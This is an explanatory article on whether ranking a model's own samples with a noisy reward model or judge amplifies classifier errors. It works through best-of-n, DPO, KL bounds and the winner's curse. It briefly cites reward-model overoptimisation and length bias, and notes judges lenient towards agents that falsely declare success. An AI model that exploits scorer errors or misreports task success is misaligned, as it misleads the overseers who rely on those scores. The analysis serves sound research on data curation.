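# Does ranking a model's own samples with a noisy classifier amplify the classifier's errors?

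## What is rank-and-select data construction, and what could "amplify" mean?

Rank-and-select data construction makes training data for a language model from the model's own output. A developer samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each with an automatic classifier, and keeps either the highest-scored response as an example to imitate or the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses as a pair showing which to favour. No person has to label individual responses, so the method scales to hundreds of thousands of prompts. But every classifier makes errors, so a response can rank first because it is good or because the classifier overrated it. The question is how strongly selection favours overrated responses, and what happens to the classifier's errors once a model trains on the selected responses.

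### From a prompt to a training example

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different response on each run. A developer samples n responses to one prompt, and these form the pool. For each response in the pool, the classifier takes the prompt and the response as input and returns a number, and the developer ranks the pool by these numbers. People in the field call the classifier a "reward model" if it was trained on preferences between responses, and a "judge" if it is a large language model prompted to score responses. Reward models and judges differ in price and accuracy, but either can supply the numbers for ranking.

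One option is best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scored response. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws 16 responses per prompt, keeps the top one if its score clears a threshold, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses, raising the probability of each one token by token. The process then repeats with the updated model. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a variant in which the candidates are chains of reasoning from a separate teacher model. The best one is kept only if it helps a scoring model predict the user's next item better than it can from the user's history alone.

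The alternative is to keep the worst-of-n too and train on the best and worst responses as a pair. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, did this for a family of Japanese language models. They sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train and had gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They labelled the top response "chosen" and the bottom one "rejected". They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2, and they discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 144,131 for the larger.

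Pools often hold more than four samples. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) says five is a common choice, calls pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest the conventional practice, and tests that practice with up to 200 samples. A recipe in *BEACON* (2025) uses 16 samples, ranks them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and drops any prompt whose 16 scores are identical. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) uses the best and worst of 64 samples to train a better reward model.

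The usual way to train a language model on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a replacement for reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

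where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model (normally a frozen copy from before this training), and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference, and the loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. At the first step both log-ratios are zero, so every pair contributes log 2, about 0.69. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference; Liu and colleagues used 0.5. The gradient gives most weight to pairs that the model still orders against their label. No classifier score appears anywhere in the formula. Once a pair exists, a gap of five points and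 a gap of half a point count alike, and a wrong label enters the loss in exactly the same form as a right one.

### Why the classifier is often small

Every response in the pool needs a score, including the ones the developer will discard. A set of 100,000 prompts with 16 responses each requires 1.6 million scores, and a loop that resamples from the updated model repeats this scoring every round.

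Small classifiers keep the cost low. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-family encoders, which read a text and output a label directly, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The encoders cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much and classified about as well or better. But the tasks were sorting film reviews by sentiment and articles by topic, and rating an open-ended answer is much harder.

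On harder judgments, the savings come with errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. On the hardest cases, even the best judge got fewer than 70% right. The few judges accurate enough to trust were too expensive for the millions of judgments that training and data curation require, and the affordable open models were far less accurate. Sun and colleagues narrowed the gap by training judges with 9 and 35 billion parameters. These came closest to the expensive judges, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

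A common compromise is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small one to copy its labels. The LLM-jp-4 project did this to filter web pages for its training corpus. A 32-billion-parameter model rated 450,000 documents for educational value, and a BERT-based classifier was trained on those ratings. The classifier then scored all 24.5 billion documents in about a day and a half on 128 GPUs. The project used the large judge directly for its preference pairs, which involved far fewer responses. A classifier trained to copy a large model's labels can learn that model's errors and add some of its own.

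### Score, true quality and error

Write the classifier's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

where $q$ is true quality, meaning the rating that a trusted but costly judge would give, and $e$ is classifier error, the difference between the two. Trusted ratings are expensive. For the 1,019 agent runs in their benchmark, Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each run and two senior reviewers settle the splits, and the whole labelling effort took roughly 800 hours, about 47 minutes a run.

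A classifier's raw output has arbitrary units, so the subtraction makes sense only once the score and true quality are on a common scale. The natural conversion makes a response that is truly one point better score one point higher on average. Fitting a model to predict quality from the score instead would pull extreme scores towards the middle and hide some of the error that selection might pick up.

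A score can be informative even if most of the items it rates highly are bad. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score code files for completeness and executability, then checked the scores by trying to build each repository into a runnable package. Only 19.5% of repositories scoring above 0.5 built successfully, but that was about twice the 9% rate for randomly chosen ones.

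Engineers often call $e$ "noise", but for a classifier with fixed weights it is a fixed property of the text. Apart from rounding, the classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again reproduces the same errors. They look random only because the classifier overrates some of the sampled texts and underrates others. A large language model used as a judge can also be noisy in the usual sense, giving the same text different scores on different calls. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge scores each response on several independent calls and the experimenters record the spread of the scores. Averaging repeated calls reduces the error that varies between them, but not the error that is fixed for each text. Detecting the fixed error takes a different source of evidence, such as a human reader, a test that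 runs the code, or a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

Classifier errors differ in whether they repeat across texts. An idiosyncratic error is specific to one wording. In *reWordBench* (2025), a reward model that ranked among the best on a standard benchmark reversed its preference between two responses when only a few words of the input changed. The first wording's effect on the scores did not carry over to the reworded version.

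Systematic error follows a recurring feature of the text and so turns up again across samples and prompts. The best-documented feature is length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates it with mathematics questions, whose correct answers a writer can compress or pad without making them wrong. If a reward model scores an incorrect answer above a correct one only because of how long the two are, that is length bias. For a feature that one can count, the two parts of the error separate as

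$$e = b\,f + u$$

where $f$ is the amount of the feature relative to the average response, $b$ is the unearned score per unit of it, and $u$ is what remains. If no other feature is at work, $u$ is the idiosyncratic part. The boundary depends on what anyone has thought to count, since a regularity that nobody has noticed sits in $u$ and passes for idiosyncratic.

Random and systematic errors can also affect training differently. Neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label corruption, but they learn errors that all point in one direction, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues about biased human raters. A second classifier may not expose a systematic error if it makes the same one. The judges that Sun and colleagues tested were all lenient towards runs in which the agent declared success but had failed.

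If the classifier makes the same error on every response in the pool, the ranking does not change. For example, if it scores every answer to a prompt two points too high, the same response still ranks first. The inflation matters only where a developer also applies an absolute cut-off, such as the score above 6 required in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, because it then affects which prompts enter the data.

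### Four meanings of "amplify"

People who say that selection amplifies a classifier's errors may mean any of four things. The example below uses a single pool, with invented numbers, to show how they differ.

| Response | True quality | Classifier error | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 6.0 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 3.5 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |

B wins with a score of 7.5 but has a true quality of 6.0, so its score is 1.5 points too high, while the average error in the pool is zero. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The size of this effect is the mean error of the winners minus the mean error of the pool. Estimating it requires trusted ratings for a few hundred winners and for one randomly drawn response from each of the same pools. The lowest of n scores likewise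 tends to be too low. D's score is 1.5 points too low, so B and D appear to be 4.5 points apart when the true gap is 1.5. An overstated score does not necessarily cause harm, since B is still better than the average response in its pool and neither fine-tuning nor DPO uses the score after selection.

Someone worried about what the training data contains is more likely to use "amplify" to mean enrichment, where a particular kind of error is more common among the chosen responses than in the whole pool. If 10% of all sampled responses are wrong answers that the classifier rates as right, and 25% of the chosen ones are, the enrichment is 2.5. A value of 1 means that selection left the share unchanged. Chosen and rejected responses need separate counts, because errors that raise the score should be more common among the chosen responses, and errors that lower it among the rejected ones. Some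 features are easy to count by machine. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type. But readers sometimes have good reason to favour a longer answer, so a rise in length among the chosen responses shows enrichment of error only if it persists when comparing responses of equal true quality.

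A stricter test for preference pairs is whether the label is right. A pair is misordered if its chosen response has lower true quality than its rejected response, and the measure is the share of misordered pairs in the data. The fair baseline for this share is pairs drawn at random from the same pool and ordered by the same classifier. In the invented pool, two of the six possible pairs, B over A and C over D, are misordered. The best-versus-worst pair, B over D, is in the right order even though the classifier picked neither the truly best response nor the truly worst. The general rate of misordering can't be inferred from one invented pool.

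The last meaning concerns how often the trained model shows the error's signature, such as empty padding, in responses to prompts that were not in the training set. Comparing that rate with the model's rate before training shows whether it picked up the habit. A stricter test compares it with the rate in the selected data, which a trained model can exceed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses "amplifies" in this stricter sense when it cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback turned a slight skew towards length in preference data into a much larger one. Attributing the habit to the classifier's errors also requires a control, which is a second copy of the model trained in the same way on responses that a trusted judge picked from the same pools. If that copy pads its answers just as much, the cause is the pools or the training method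 rather than the classifier.

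## How strong is the selection pressure of taking the top or bottom of n samples?

Selection can amplify an error only by changing which responses reach the training data. The size of this change depends mainly on the number of samples in the pool. We can calculate it without knowing what the classifier measures or how often it is wrong, because ranking uses only the order of the scores.

### Where the winner comes from

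A response's score quantile $u$ is the probability that a random response from the model to the same prompt scores no higher. If no two responses have the same score, the quantile of a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. We also assume that the n samples are independent, as they are when a developer draws each one from the same fixed model with the same settings.

The best-of-n has a quantile below some value $t$ only if all n samples do. Each falls below $t$ with probability $t$, so all of them do with probability $t^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

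$$f_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

Taking the highest-scoring of n samples multiplies a response's original probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$, where u is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form. The response with the highest possible score becomes n times as likely. With n = 5, the median response keeps 5/16 of its original probability. With n = 100, its multiplier is about $10^{-28}$, so in practice it is never selected.

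The highest-scoring of n samples has an average quantile of n/(n+1), which is also the probability that it outscores one fresh sample. If we draw n+1 samples and set one aside, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest is among the remaining n with probability n/(n+1). For the worst-of-n, replacing $u$ with $1-u$ gives a density of $n(1-u)^{n-1}$ and an average quantile of 1/(n+1).

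### Selection pressure in nats

The usual summary of how far selection moves a distribution is the KL divergence. If $\pi$ is the model's original distribution over responses and $\pi^{(n)}$ the distribution of winners, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(n)}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable selection makes a winning response, averaged over winners. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if selection changes nothing. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses it as a measure of how much optimisation has been done.

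The ratio inside the logarithm is just $n\,u^{n-1}$, so an integral over quantiles is enough:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because the second integral equals $-1/n$, by integration by parts. The table applies the formula to several pool sizes, including the four samples of the LLM-jp-4 recipe, the 16 of BEACON and the 64 of West-of-N. Its last column shows how much of the model's output has a multiplier above 1.

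| Pool size n | Winner's average score quantile | KL divergence (nats) | Responses that selection makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | top 50% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | top 37% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.81 | top 33% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | top 17% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | top 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | top 4.5% |
| 200 | 0.995 | 4.30 | top 2.6% |

Selection pressure grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, while the compute needed to generate and score them grows linearly. Going from one sample to five adds 0.81 nats of pressure, more than the 0.69 nats added by going from 100 to 200.

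Worst-of-$n$ sampling has the same KL divergence from the original distribution as best-of-$n$, since replacing $u$ with $1-u$ only reverses the axis. The rejected response in a best-versus-worst pair is therefore as atypical of the model as the chosen one.

A developer can also get less pressure out of a pool of the same size. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a softer rule that draws the winner at random from the pool, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the classifier score. At $\beta = 0$ the rule picks any sample with equal chance, and as $\beta$ grows it turns into best-of-n. If scores run from 0 to $R$, the KL divergence is at most

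$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta R}}$$

For 16 samples and $\beta R = 1$, the bound is 0.90 nats, about half the figure for strict best-of-16. The bound is loose for large $\beta$, where it tends to $\log n$, nearly one nat above the formula in the table.

### When responses repeat or scores tie

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, which researchers had long treated as the exact value. A language model can produce only a finite number of responses, so each response takes up an interval of quantiles as wide as its probability. Selection can't favour one end of the interval over the other, because both belong to the same text. The multiplier for the response's probability is therefore the average of $n\,u^{n-1}$ over the quantiles $u$ in its interval.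 This averaging makes the multipliers more even, which keeps the distribution closer to the original and lowers the KL divergence.

Their simplest example has two possible responses, each with probability 1/2, and the classifier prefers the second. The first wins only if all n samples are copies of it, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. The KL divergence is then

$$\log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

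The term $h$ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Once the preferred response wins nearly every time, a larger pool barely increases the divergence. At n = 5 it is 0.55 nats where the formula gives 0.81, and at n = 100 it is 0.69 where the formula gives 3.62.

The same thing happens when a classifier has few distinct scores, even if the responses are all different. Suppose it returns only pass or fail, half the responses pass, and the developer breaks ties at random. Selection then shifts probability from the failing half to the passing half without changing the proportions within each half, so the KL divergence is the same as in the two-response example. Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two responses share a score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) built on an earlier version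 of their paper and extended the upper bound to classifiers that give many responses the same score.

Many classifiers saturate, giving their highest score to a large share of responses. If that share is $t$, no response can become more than $1/t$ times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log(1/t)$ for any pool size. Aminian and colleagues use $1/t$ in their bounds on how far best-of-n falls short of the best achievable quality. If a judge gives full marks to 30% of the answers to an easy prompt, the limit is 1.20 nats, which the formula exceeds at eight samples. If every response gets the same score, selection is random and the divergence is zero. BEACON removes these cases by dropping prompts with 16 identical scores.

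Saturation limits the selection pressure towards overrated responses as well as towards good ones, because drawing more samples doesn't raise the share of overrated responses among those with full marks. Ties can also make the pressure unequal between the two sides of a pair. If a judge gives many good answers the top mark but spreads bad ones over many low scores, the chosen response's score stops rising once it reaches the top mark, while the rejected response's score keeps falling as the pool grows.

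The formula's accuracy depends on the chance of drawing the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so it is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition. For example, if each token in a 50-token response has a probability of 0.7, the response has a probability of about 2 in 100 million. If that were the most likely response to the prompt, the error at n = 200 would be below 0.002 nats.

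Short factual answers often don't meet the condition. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers to "What is the capital of France?" from Gemma 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, and found that the formula greatly overestimated the true value at around 20 samples. For such prompts, they propose an estimate based on the probability the model assigns to the winning response, which a developer can get directly from the model.

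In another of their examples, selection pressure levels off and then rises again as n grows. The example has five possible responses. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off at about log 4, or 1.39 nats, once the best of the four common responses is selected nearly every time. It rises again only as n approaches 10,000, when the rare response starts to appear in the pool. If that response scored highest because of a classifier error, tests with ordinary pool sizes would almost never find it.

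### The distance between chosen and rejected responses

Preference training compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so the distance between those two distributions matters as well as the distance of each from the original. The integral has the same form as before, with the worst-of-n density in place of the original distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best}\,\|\,\text{worst}) = (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\big[\log u - \log(1-u)\big]\,du$$

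The average of $\log u$ over winners is $-1/n$, as before. For a winner, $1-u$ has the same distribution as the lowest of n uniform draws, and the average logarithm of that is $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$. Subtracting cancels the $1/n$ and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best}\,\|\,\text{worst}) = (n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

This derivation assumes continuous scores and independent draws. Gui and colleagues evaluate the same integrals to set a training target for a model that learns from pairs of best and worst samples.

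The result is exactly 1 nat at n = 2, where the classifier just orders a random pair. It rises to 8.3 nats at n = 5 and about 513 at n = 100, so even a pool of five separates the two sides much more than random pairing does.

The KL divergence is as large as 513 nats because it averages the logarithms of density ratios, and a high-scoring response has almost no chance of coming last. With a pool of 100, the density at the 99th percentile is 37 for chosen responses and about $10^{-196}$ for rejected ones. This does not mean there is 513 times as much to learn. In practice, the score alone separates chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. A pool of five already comes close, since only 1 chosen response in 32 scores below the model's median. Any feature that reliably raises the score will therefore be common among chosen responses and rare among rejected ones, whether or not it is related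 to quality.

Coarse scores also shrink this distance, but they do not cap it. With the pass-or-fail classifier above, the distance is $(1-2^{1-n})\log(2^n-1)$, which is 3.2 nats at n = 5 and 69 at n = 100. The distance keeps growing with n because a passing response becomes less likely to be the worst of its pool.

### Keeping the top share of a whole dataset

Instead of picking one winner per prompt, a developer can score a whole dataset and keep the top fraction $q$. Every kept item becomes $1/q$ times as common as before and every other item disappears, so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for everything kept, and

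$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{q}$$

Keeping the top 10% of samples produces a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the original distribution, and keeping the top 1% produces 4.61. Taking the best of 100 is milder than keeping the top 1%, by almost exactly one nat, because a pool of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nothing from the top 1%, in which case best-of-100 returns a lower-ranked sample. Matched by KL divergence, best-of-5 corresponds to keeping the top 45% of a dataset, best-of-100 to the top 2.7% and best-of-200 to the top 1.4%.

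A cut-off also gives higher-scoring responses for the same average number of samples. Beirami and colleagues study a method that samples responses to one prompt until one passes a threshold. If one response in five passes, the method needs five samples on average, and the accepted response beats a fresh sample 90% of the time by the classifier's own scores, compared with 83% for best-of-5. But the threshold method also moves the distribution further from the model's original one, with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats compared with at most 0.81 for best-of-5. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate.

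A cut-off across a whole dataset also selects among prompts, so it can be affected by an error shared by every answer to a prompt, which best-of-n cannot. Part of the $\log(1/q)$ then comes from changes in the mix of prompts, and only the rest from changes in the responses within each prompt. The figures for n = 4 above do not include the effect of the LLM-jp-4 recipe's cut-offs.

### How common can one kind of response become?

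KL divergence describes the whole distribution. Someone worried about one kind of error, such as a wrong answer that the classifier rates as right, needs to know how common that kind can become. Let $p$ be its frequency among all the responses the model samples. A response of that kind can win only if the pool contains at least one, so its frequency among winners is at most

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The frequency reaches this bound only if responses of that kind outscore all others every time.

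| Frequency before selection | Most it can reach, n = 5 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 15% | 63% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The enrichment can never exceed n, and its maximum is close to n for rare kinds of response. With small pools, a rare error therefore stays fairly rare however badly the classifier misjudges it. With a pool of 100, however, an error found in 1% of responses could make up most of the training data. The same bound applies to the rejected samples, for kinds of response that the classifier underrates. Selection can also nearly eliminate a kind of response. A kind that always scores below everything else is chosen as the top sample only when it fills the whole pool. This has probability $p^n$, or 1 in 100,000 for a kind that makes up 10% of responses at n = 5.

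The bound can also be used to check reported numbers. If a trait appears in 10% of sampled responses, it can appear in at most 19% of chosen ones with two samples and 27% with three, so ranking alone needs at least three samples to raise the rate to 25%. If a reported rise exceeds the bound, something besides the ranking contributed to it, such as a filter on prompts.

Mroueh gives a companion figure, the total variation distance, which is the largest change that selection can make to the frequency of any set of responses. For best-of-n it is at most

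$$n^{-1/(n-1)}\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

or 53 percentage points at n = 5 and 94 at n = 100. The limit at n = 5 applies to a kind that starts at 33% and always scores highest, which rises to 87%.

Most errors fall well short of these limits, since an overrated response still has to compete with good ones. What decides the outcome is how often the kind appears at each score quantile. If $p(u)$ is its share among responses at quantile $u$, its frequency after selection is

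$$\int_0^1 p(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As the pool grows, the frequency of a kind of error among the selected responses approaches its frequency at the very top of the score range. Suppose the error appears in 1% of all responses but 20% of the top-scoring 1%, and is spread evenly over the rest. Best-of-5 raises its frequency to only 1.7%, while best-of-100 raises it to 13%. An audit of randomly drawn responses would show 1% in both cases, so a developer who plans to use large pools learns more by checking the highest-scoring responses.

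### Movement without direction

None of these calculations uses true quality. For the same n, the KL divergence is the same whether the classifier is perfect, scores by length, or assigns each text an arbitrary number, provided no scores tie. The perfect classifier returns the best response in the pool, the length classifier returns the longest, and the arbitrary classifier returns an ordinary response that happened to get a high number.

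The total variation distance limits how far average quality can rise or fall. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the change can't exceed 10 times that distance, or 5.3 points at n = 5. This limit is too wide to help much in predicting whether a particular classifier will improve the data.

Aminian and colleagues found that the effect of selection depended on the classifier. They sampled responses to safety prompts from OLMo 2 1B, a small open-weight model, and selected among them with either a strong reward model or a weaker one. A large language model judged true quality, which declined in large pools when they used the weaker reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured such declines in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers usually plot them against KL divergence. The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart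 in RL with KL penalty* proves that when extreme errors are common enough, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores with essentially no gain in true quality. When extreme errors are rare and unrelated to quality, optimising the score under a KL penalty does raise true quality.

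## How much of a winning score is classifier error?

A typical winning score is part quality and part classifier error, and their shares depend on how much each varies within the pool. If both follow normal distributions, the shares are easy to calculate exactly.

### The Gaussian model

Take the responses a model could give to one prompt. Suppose that their true quality $q$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and that classifier error $e$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. (An error shared by the whole pool would not affect the ranking.) Suppose also that the two are independent, so that the quality of a response gives no clue to whether the classifier overrates it. The score $s = q + e$ then has mean $\mu$, and its variance and reliability are

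$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Reliability is 0 if the scores are arbitrary and 1 if they are perfect. It equals the square of the correlation between score and true quality within the pool, so a reliability of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71.

Each score is $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal draw. The winner has the largest $z$ of the $n$ samples, so on average it scores $\sigma\kappa$ above $\mu$, where $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The value of $\kappa$ is 0.56 at $n = 2$, 1.16 at $n = 5$, 1.77 at $n = 16$ and 2.51 at $n = 100$.

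To see how much of that advantage is real, let $r = (q-\mu) - h^2(s-\mu)$, the part of true quality that the score does not predict. Its covariance with the score is $\sigma_q^2 - h^2\sigma^2$, which is zero. Normal variables of this kind with zero covariance are independent, so selecting on the score leaves $r$ unchanged, with a mean of zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}]-\mu = h^2\sigma\kappa, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{win}}] = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa$$

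A share $h^2$ of the winner's advantage is true quality, and the remaining $1-h^2$ is error. Pool size appears only in $\kappa$, which multiplies both parts. As the pool grows, the winner's true quality and the error in its score therefore both rise, but their shares of the advantage stay the same.

### A worked case

Suppose true quality and classifier error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, so that $h^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.41$. With five samples, the winner scores 1.64 points above the average response, of which 0.82 is quality and 0.82 is error. With 100 samples, it scores 3.55 points above average, and quality and error each contribute 1.77.

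A perfect classifier would pick a response 1.16 points better than average from a pool of five and 2.51 points better from a pool of 100. The classifier with reliability 0.5 achieves 71% of that gain in both cases. In general the fraction achieved is $h$, the square root of the reliability, so the share of the gain that is lost is smaller than the share of the winning score that is error.

These are averages, and individual winners vary. At $h^2 = 0.5$, the chance that the winner is truly worse than the model's average response is exactly 1/(n+1), or one in six at n = 5 and one in 101 at n = 100. By symmetry, the probability that the classifier overrated the winner is n/(n+1), compared with one half for a random response. The classifier overrates 2.3% of all responses by more than 2 points, but 8% of best-of-5 winners and 38% of best-of-100 winners. At n = 100, selection makes errors this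 large about 17 times as common, even though it also makes the average winner much better.

The next table keeps the spread of true quality at 1 point and varies the reliability.

| Reliability h² | Quality gain, n = 5 | Error, n = 5 | Quality gain, n = 100 | Error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 2.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
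| 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.31 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

Even the classifier in the bottom row improves the data a little, although nine tenths of its winner's advantage is error.

Reliability depends on the prompt as well as the classifier. Suppose the classifier's error always has a standard deviation of 1 point. Reliability is then 0.8 for a prompt whose responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.2 if that standard deviation is half a point. If all the responses are equally good, the winning response's whole advantage in score is error. A correlation measured across many prompts can be misleading, because much of it may come from the classifier telling easy prompts from hard ones, which does not help it rank responses to the same prompt.

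We can divide the error's contribution further when part of the error depends on a feature such as length. If the error is $e = bf + u$, as before, and $f$ and $u$ are normal and independent of quality and of each other, the feature accounts for a share $b^2\sigma_f^2/\sigma^2$ of the winner's advantage, where $\sigma_f$ is the feature's standard deviation. If length explains half the error variance in the worked case, a quarter of the winner's advantage is credit for length rather than quality. The average winner is then 0.58 standard deviations longer than the average response at n = 5 and 1.25 standard deviations longer at n = 100.

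### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The term "winner's curse" first appeared in a 1971 article on bidding for oil and gas leases, according to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, wrote the article. They claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases, as *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* recounts. They argued that this happened because the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the lease, an explanation that *On Competitive Bidding* quotes and supports with a formal model. This tendency holds even if the companies' estimates are correct on average. Thaler (1988) suggests reproducing the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be below the jar's value, and the winning bid above it.

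A jar of coins is worth the same to every bidder, so the differences between their estimates are all error, which corresponds to $h^2 = 0$. Responses in a pool usually differ in quality, so part of the winning response's score advantage is real.

Harrison and March extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general in 1984, and Smith and Winkler (2006) named it the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is $\kappa$ for n = 3, and all of it is error. The overstatement shrinks as the true values move apart. It averages 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figures, 0.22 and 0.05.

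Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before relying on it. In the Gaussian model, this means multiplying a response's score advantage by $h^2$. If every response in the pool has the same reliability, shrinking makes the scores right on average but doesn't change which response wins.

An overstated score and a poor choice are therefore separate problems. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three quantities: how far the winning estimate exceeds the winner's true value, how far it exceeds the true value of the best option, and how much worse the winner is than that best option. The third, which the paper calls regret, equals the first minus the second. In the worked case, the three are 0.82, 0.48 and 0.34 points with five samples, and 1.77, 1.04 and 0.73 with 100. Regret matters most for training data, because training doesn't use the winner's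 score.

### An experimental check with prompt rewrites

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the Gaussian formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba writes four new versions of its instruction. The loop scores each version on a set of test questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying messages from bank customers, and solving school math problems.

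Their Proposition 1 gives the average amount by which the best version's measured gain exceeds its true gain:

$$(1-h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\kappa + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the spread of measured gains among versions in the same round, and $h_w^2$ is the reliability of those gains. The term $c$ is an error that all the versions share because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. It does not affect which version wins, and it averages zero when the questions are fresh. Without this error, the result is the breeder's equation from animal breeding, in which the improvement from selection is $h^2$ times the measured advantage of the selected animals.

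To check the formula, Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 questions that the loop had not used for selection. They split these questions into a selection set of 8 to 256 questions and a larger set, whose scores they treated as the true scores. They picked each round's winner on the selection set and measured its advantage over the other versions on both sets. They repeated this for 200 splits in each of nine settings, which varied the model, task and software.

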